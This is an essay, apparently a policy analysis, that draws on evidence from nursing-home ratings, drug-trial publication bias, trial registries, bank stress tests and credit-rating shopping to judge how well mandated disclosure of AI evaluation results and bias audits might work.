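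The complaints are not fully independent evidence, because the state's records include some that Medicare had already considered in its ratings. Some agreement between complaints and inspections was therefore likely. There was also an exception to the pattern: homes that raised their rating from four inspection stars to five through self-reporting had significantly fewer complaints than other homes with four inspection stars, which suggests that some self-reported improvements were genuine.

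Han and colleagues also estimated how many homes were inflating their ratings. They built a statistical model from homes they considered honest and looked for others whose ratings were higher than the model could explain. It flagged 184 of 3,033 suspect records, each covering one home in one year. NIHCM (2017), the foundation that funded the work, summarized this as at least 6 percent of nursing homes. But the flagged records were 6 percent of the suspect records and only 4 percent of all 4,378 records. The "honest" group also excluded every home whose rating had risen after self-reporting, so the model may have flagged some homes that had really improved. The later journal version, *Winning at All Costs* (2018), still argues that self-reported measures make the ratings misleading.

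Stronger evidence comes from HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general. Unlike Han and colleagues, the investigators had a separate record of the events that homes were supposed to report. They used hospitals' bills to identify residents who had gone to the hospital after a serious fall, then checked whether the nursing home had reported it. They found 42,864 such falls in the year to June 2023, according to slides from LTCCC (2026), a group that campaigns for better nursing-home care. Homes had not reported about 18,400 of them.

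The nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported their residents' serious falls. A home that has 20 serious falls and reports 5 looks twice as safe as a home of the same size that has 10 and reports them all. Families who used the published rates to avoid falls may therefore have chosen homes that failed to report them. Medicare's administrators agreed with both of the HHS inspector general's recommendations for improving the data, but the inspector general's office still lists the recommendations as open, with an update due in January 2027.

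California's yearly summary of AI safety incidents will have the same weakness, because it will count only the incidents that the office learns about. A developer that looks hard for incidents and reports them all could seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look. Outsiders can't rerun an incident or a fall as they often can a test, so officials would need to check the count against records that developers don't control, just as hospital bills provide a check on nursing homes. Reports from customers or the victims of an attack might work.

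### The drug trials that journals left out

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all the trials it ran to support the application. The FDA also receives each trial's plan in advance, so the company can't quietly change the main outcome afterward. Doctors, however, mostly learn about drugs from medical journals, which receive only what researchers choose to submit.

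*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published literature. The files contained 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published accurately | Published as positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
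| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals presented 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94 percent, as positive. In the FDA's files, which also included unpublished trials, 51 percent were positive. The missing trials explain only part of the difference. If the journals had described the 51 published trials as the FDA did, 37, or 73 percent, would have been positive. The rest of the gap came from 11 trials whose articles highlighted a favorable result that was not the planned main outcome.

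On average, the drugs worked better than a placebo, but the benefit was smaller than it appeared in the journals. Turner and colleagues found a benefit of 0.31 standard deviations of patients' scores in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. They could not tell how much of the difference was due to the companies and how much was due to journal editors rejecting negative results.

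A developer that runs many tests can distort the record in both of these ways, by withholding a bad result or emphasizing a secondary one. No agency holds a complete file that researchers could compare with the results in system cards, as they can for drug trials, because none of the state laws on frontier models requires approval before release.

### What changed after trials had to be registered

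Registering a trial means recording its details, including what it will measure, in a public database, ideally before the trial starts. The US database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004, leading journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post results.

In an update of the antidepressant study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had accurately published 47 percent of the trials that the FDA didn't consider positive, up from 11 percent for the older drugs. Journal articles overstated the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older ones.

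This is encouraging evidence for disclosure rules, but the sample is small. Two of the four drugs accounted for all eight trials that companies failed to publish accurately, so the improvement may depend on which companies happened to be in the study. Turner and colleagues add that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have led companies to improve their reporting even without the new rules.

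Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found a much larger change in big heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 57 percent of the published trials showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, and afterward only 8 percent did. The share may have fallen because researchers could no longer pick the most favorable outcome after seeing the data. But standard treatment had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to do better, and researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects. Comparing two periods can't separate these explanations.

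The antidepressant data help a little because they include both the trial results and what the journals published. The FDA judged about half the trials positive in each period. So for these drugs, the trials were no less successful than before, but companies changed how they reported them. The much steeper fall that Kaplan and Irvin found probably had other causes as well.

### The results that sponsors never posted

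The duty to post results took full effect only after the government clarified it in a rule that applied from 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked every trial they could identify with results due under the rule by September 2019.

| Status of the 4,209 trials due | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
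| Results submitted within the one-year limit | 1,722 | 41% |
| Results submitted late | 964 | 23% |
| No results submitted | 1,523 | 36% |

The share submitted on time had stopped rising in July 2018. These figures are seven years old and don't show how well sponsors comply today. DeVito and colleagues blamed weak enforcement. Regulators could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial, but there was no sign that they had. By the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, they could have collected more than $5 billion in fines.

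After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. Sponsors with many registered trials also did far better than those with few. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31 percent reported on time. Large AI developers resemble the experienced companies more than the small sponsors, which is a reason to expect better compliance from them, although New York's employers also include many large companies.

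DeVito and colleagues could name the sponsors and count the missing results because each trial was already listed in a public registry with a due date. Researchers who looked for New York's bias audits had no such list, so they couldn't tell a missing audit from one that the law didn't require. A registry of AI evaluations would let outsiders see which required results a developer had not yet published. If the developer had to state its main measure in advance, they could also see whether it had changed.

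Registration would be easier to evade for AI tests than for drug trials. A drug trial needs hundreds of patients and takes months or years, so a company can't easily run it in secret and register it after seeing the result. A developer can run an automated test privately in an afternoon and register only the tests it knows the model will pass. Registration would work better for tests that an outside evaluator runs with questions the developer hasn't seen, or for slow and expensive studies of people working with a model.

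## Field evidence from finance

A registry can show that a result is missing, but not whether a published result came from a hard enough test. Bank regulators faced this problem when they began publishing stress test results, which estimate whether banks could survive a bad recession. The US results of 2009 gave investors new information and may have helped end a panic. The European tests of 2010 and 2011 passed banks that needed rescuing within months.

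### How a stress test works

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators calculate a bank's capital ratio by dividing its capital by its assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones.

Suppose a bank has €8 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 8 percent. The regulator describes a two-year recession, and the bank estimates that it would lose €9 billion on loans and earn €5 billion from its ordinary business. Ignoring taxes and changes in its assets, it would end with €4 billion of capital, a ratio of 4 percent. If the pass mark is 5 percent, the bank fails the test and needs another €1 billion of capital.

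If the bank forecast earnings of €7 billion, it would pass with 6 percent, even though its loans and the recession were the same. *Stress Testing in Wartime and in Peacetime* (Schuermann, 2016) cites research that attributes much of the weakness of Europe's early tests to such optimistic forecasts. In the 2011 European test, 42 percent of banks expected to earn more than they lost, compared with 16 percent in the 2009 US test.

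### What investors learned from the US test

The 2009 test covered the 19 largest US bank holding companies. Supervisors compared the banks' loss estimates with their own benchmarks and published results for each bank. In the harsher of two scenarios, the banks would lose 9.1 percent of their loans in two years, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) reports that ten banks needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital. They had six months to raise it, and the Treasury offered money as a fallback. Schuermann reports that only one of the ten, the lender GMAC, needed the Treasury's money.

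In a 2010 working paper, *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*, Morgan, Peristiani and Savino examined how the banks' shares moved around each official announcement. The shares of the banks that would fall short had dropped behind the others before the government announced the test, which shows that investors had already worked out which banks those would be. Investors had not worked out how large the shortfalls would be.

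The ten banks' shares rose relative to the others when the results appeared, which surprised the researchers. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) suggests that investors had feared larger gaps. After the researchers adjusted for the gap that investors seemed to expect, shares of banks with larger announced gaps did worse. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers inferred those expectations from earlier share-price movements at just 19 banks.

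Heitz and Wheeler note that studies of other stress tests have had mixed results. One reason may be that good news about some banks cancels out bad news about others in an average. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner allowed for this and found that the Federal Reserve's tests produce information about both individual banks and the industry.

### The Irish banks and Dexia

In July 2010 Europe's banking supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion, according to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010). Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Banks passed. Ireland asked for an international rescue that November, and in March 2011 a separate Irish test found that the country's four largest banks needed €24 billion. Schuermann writes that all four had passed in 2010, but the official list includes only two of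 them.

In July 2011, the next European stress test gave Dexia, a Belgian bank, a capital ratio above 10 percent in the adverse scenario, more than twice the pass mark. By October, Dexia needed rescuing. The European Commission replied that markets for government debt had worsened since the test, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). Debt markets had worsened, but a stress test is supposed to cover that kind of deterioration.

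| | US, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with published results | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Banks that fell short | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Combined shortfall | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Government debt | Treated as nearly safe | Marked down only if held for trading | Provisions for losses, but no default |
| Money for banks that fell short | Offered by the US Treasury | Left to each country | Left to each country |

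The US scenario was not extreme overall. The ECB (2010) reports that the scenario's designers put its probability at roughly 10 to 15 percent, and actual unemployment soon exceeded the figure it assumed. But it was severe on house prices, the US banks' main weakness, whereas the European tests were mildest on government debt, the main worry in Europe.

The 2010 European stress test required banks to mark down the government bonds they held for trading, but not their much larger long-term holdings, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011). The 2011 test required provisions for the long-term holdings too. For the lowest-rated bonds, the provision was about 15 percent, based on a 36 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss in a default. In 2012, private holders of Greek government bonds lost more than half of the bonds' face value. The European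 Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) says its approach was in line with the EU's commitment to prevent a member state from defaulting. An official body could hardly publish a test that assumed this commitment would fail.

Both tests also measured capital, not whether a bank could keep borrowing. Dexia relied heavily on short-term loans, and a bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash if its lenders stop lending.

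The 2011 failure happened even though the European Banking Authority published about 3,200 figures for each bank, up from fewer than 150 the year before. The 2011 figures were more useful than the pass marks because they included each bank's holdings of government debt by country, so an analyst who expected Greece to default could calculate the losses herself.

Schuermann thinks the money available for failing banks matters a great deal, because supervisors may avoid a harsh test if they can't fix the problems it reveals. The coordinators of Europe's tests could not force a bank to raise capital, according to *Banking's Final Exam*. AI regulators could also be tempted to avoid harsh tests if they have no practical response to a dangerous result.

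The three tests differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Two tests of Spanish banks are easier to compare. No Spanish bank had to raise capital after the 2011 test, but a 2012 test by outside consultants found that seven banking groups needed €57 billion. Schuermann attributes such gaps partly to the use of independent models, but he works for Oliver Wyman, the firm that ran the 2012 test. Spain's economy also worsened between the two tests, which may explain some of the gap.

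Even the flawed 2011 test did some good. Banks in the sample raised about €50 billion in the four months before the cut-off date, a third of it from governments. Without this new capital, 20 banks would have failed the test instead of eight. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* reports that the main capital ratio of the banks in the US test rose from 5.6 percent in 2008 to 11.3 percent in 2012. Regulators in both cases could press weak banks to raise capital, whereas New York City's law requires no action after a bad audit.

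### When publishing results does harm

*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) analyzes several ways publication can backfire. For example, it can stop banks from sharing risks. Suppose ten banks know that one of them will lose €10 billion, but not which one, and each can survive a loss of €2 billion. If they agree in advance to split the loss, each pays €1 billion and all survive. If a published test identifies the losing bank before they agree, the other nine have no reason to share its loss, and it fails.

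Publication can also set off a bank run. Depositors who think a bank is sound may still withdraw their money because they expect others to panic at a bad result. Official results also give traders less reason to do their own research, so supervisors learn less from market prices.

The drawback of disclosure most relevant to AI is that banks may prepare for the test instead of reducing their risks. Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests* reports that Goldstein and Sapra advise the Federal Reserve to keep its models secret but publish each bank's detailed exposures, so outsiders can check whether a bank "cheated". They still conclude that disclosure is beneficial overall because it makes the financial system more stable.

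Publication may also make the test less demanding. The Reserve Bank of Australia explains that supervisors usually keep results confidential, which lets them use harsher scenarios without alarming the public. Berlin notes in *Disclosure of stress test results* that regulators have also argued that banks speak more frankly to examiners in private. California's confidential reports on risks from developers' internal use of AI could therefore contain worse news than a system card, but the public can't tell whether they do. Writing about the Federal Reserve's 2020 tests in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argue that disclosure is the main point of a stress test and that withholding banks' results weakens its credibility.

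### Too many results just above the line

In the 2011 European stress test, four banks had a capital ratio between 4 and 5 percent, just below the pass mark. Three were in the band below that, and 16 were in the band just above the pass mark. If the numbers changed smoothly from band to band, the 4 to 5 percent band would hold about (3 + 16) / 2 = 9.5 banks. The shortfall of 5.5 is about twice its standard error, so chance is a possible but not very likely explanation. Optimistic forecasts by banks near the pass mark could have caused the shortfall. The new capital doesn't explain it, because the shortfall is about the same size in the figures that exclude that capital.

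Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, found that US companies reported unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They estimated that 30 to 44 percent of companies heading for a small loss had managed to report a profit instead.

Durtschi and Easton (2005) objected that the method could create the gap. Burgstahler and Dichev had divided each company's profit by its market value, and companies with losses tend to have lower share prices. A loss of 1 cent on a share worth $1.25 is 0.8 percent of its value, while a profit of 1 cent on a $10 share is 0.1 percent. Dividing by market value therefore moves small losses further from zero than small profits. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) replied that neither this division nor the choice of companies explains the gap. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015) found that the gap disappeared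 after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts. That fits the idea that companies had been adjusting their results, although other changes at the time could have contributed.

With a public archive of bias audits, researchers could look for a similar gap just below an impact ratio of 0.8. A gap would not prove manipulation, because some vendors may have improved their tools until they reached that ratio.

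### Shopping for a good credit rating

A company that sells bonds usually pays for their credit ratings, and it may be able to see several agencies' opinions before choosing which to publish. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that this choice can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest.

The effect is larger when the agencies disagree more. If two agencies' errors have a standard deviation of a quarter of a notch on the rating scale, publishing only the better rating inflates the published rating by about 0.14 notches on average. For a complex security, where the errors might have a standard deviation of two notches, the inflation is 1.1 notches. A third agency would raise this to 1.7, so more competition makes the problem worse. Investors who take the ratings at face value will pay too much.

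Evidence from before the 2008 financial crisis is mixed. He, Qian and Strahan (2016) found that among mortgage-backed securities below the top rating, those with only one published rating later had higher losses than those with several, as one would expect if sellers had hidden worse ratings. Investors seem to have partly understood the risk, because the interest rates they demanded on single-rated securities predicted the losses.

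By contrast, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that among top-rated securities backed by pools of other debts, those rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one. The researchers concluded that the agencies had relaxed their standards to match each other, which ratings shopping alone would not explain. Publishing every rating would expose shopping, but it would not help if all the agencies had become too lenient.

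Bias audits are vulnerable to both problems because clients can decline to post an audit they paid for, and auditors who compete for clients have a reason to be lenient.

### Bond funds that looked safer than they were

US bond funds publish lists of the bonds they hold. They also used to send Morningstar, a company that rates funds, a summary of how safe those bonds were. In *Don't Take Their Word for It*, Chen, Cohen and Gurun (2021) compared the summaries with the holdings and found that up to 31.4 percent of funds appeared in a safer class than their bonds justified.

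Riskier bonds usually pay more interest, so a fund that earns 5 percent looks excellent among safe funds that earn 4 percent but ordinary among risky funds that also earn 5 percent. The misclassified funds received more Morningstar stars and attracted more money from investors. According to the 2019 working version, they were mediocre when compared with funds of similar risk, and they did significantly worse than their supposed peers when prices of risky bonds crashed.

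Morningstar disputed the findings, and Retirement Income Journal's *Performance enhanced bond funds* directed readers to its response. The result is sensitive to how one counts bonds with no public credit rating, because a fund may consider such a bond safe while an outsider has no rating to confirm it. This could explain some of the mismatches without any dishonesty, but it would not by itself explain why the misclassified funds did worse when risky bonds crashed.

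The holdings were public, but investors relied on a convenient summary that the funds supplied. AI leaderboards that copy developers' own scores have the same weakness. Detailed records help catch a misleading summary only if someone has the time and a reason to check them.

### Does compulsory disclosure work?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure rules routinely fail ordinary people. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it. Most people don't want to study an unfamiliar subject before each decision. Every new disclosure also competes with all the others for attention, so a form that would work alone may fail as one of hundreds. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure looks like action, costs the government little and offends few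 people. Disclosure can then replace rules that would protect people directly.

Much of the evidence on AI results fits this account, including the long system cards and the bias audits that students struggled to find. But the payday-loan experiment showed that a simple comparison can change what some people do. The argument is also weaker when the readers are professionals.

Securities law provides the best evidence for disclosure to professionals. In 1964 the US Congress extended the reporting duties of companies listed on stock exchanges to large companies whose shares traded elsewhere. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared the affected companies with similar listed ones. The shares of the most affected companies gained an extra 11.5 to 22.1 percent between the time the law was proposed and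 the time it took effect. They gained about 3.5 percent around the time each company announced that it had begun to comply.

Investors evidently valued the new rules, though some of the gain may have come at the expense of company insiders. Earlier studies by Stigler (1964) and Benston (1973) had found little benefit from the original laws of the 1930s. The costs can also be high for small companies. Bushee and Leuz (2005) found that many companies left a US market for small stocks when a later rule required them to file reports. Companies that had already been filing gained, perhaps because investors trusted the market more.

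Few small shareholders read company reports, but analysts and professional traders do, and their trades move the share price. Someone who has read nothing therefore still pays a price that reflects what the professionals know. A job applicant has no such protection, because no price adjusts when an expert finds a flaw in a bias audit of a hiring tool.

### Who could read AI results for the public

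Specialists already read some AI evaluation results. The Midas Project compares system cards with developers' promises, and Epoch AI checks benchmarks. But these groups mostly can't profit from finding a fault before others do, as a securities analyst's employer can. They also tend to focus on the most prominent models, and nobody has much reason to read a medium-sized employer's bias audit.

A large employer that spends millions on hiring software can demand job-level results and refuse to buy without them. Smaller customers would benefit if the vendor then improved the product for everyone. This works only if employers care about the results, and they have more reason to care if they expect discrimination to cost them money.

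An insurer that covers discrimination claims could charge more for a badly tested tool, and the higher premium would influence even an employer that never opened the audit. But premiums reflect expected claims, and rejected applicants rarely learn why they failed and seldom sue, so an unfair tool might still be cheap to insure. For catastrophic risks, insurers have almost no past claims from which to calculate a premium.

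A public agency would not depend on sales or claims. It could read every audit, obtain the underlying data and publish a short judgment in a fixed format. New York City's consumer department had some of these powers but overlooked most of the potential violations that the State Comptroller's staff found. An agency would need skilled staff and some independence from politicians who want good news, as the European stress tests showed.

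Private assessors could supply the expertise, but someone has to pay them. Skreta and Veldkamp found that having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias but could destroy the market for information, because few people will pay for a rating that others can use for free. Illinois will have developers hire their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to please them. A regulator could instead charge developers a fee and choose their auditors. If developers continue to choose, the law should at least make them disclose every audit they commission, including any they cancel before the auditor finishes.
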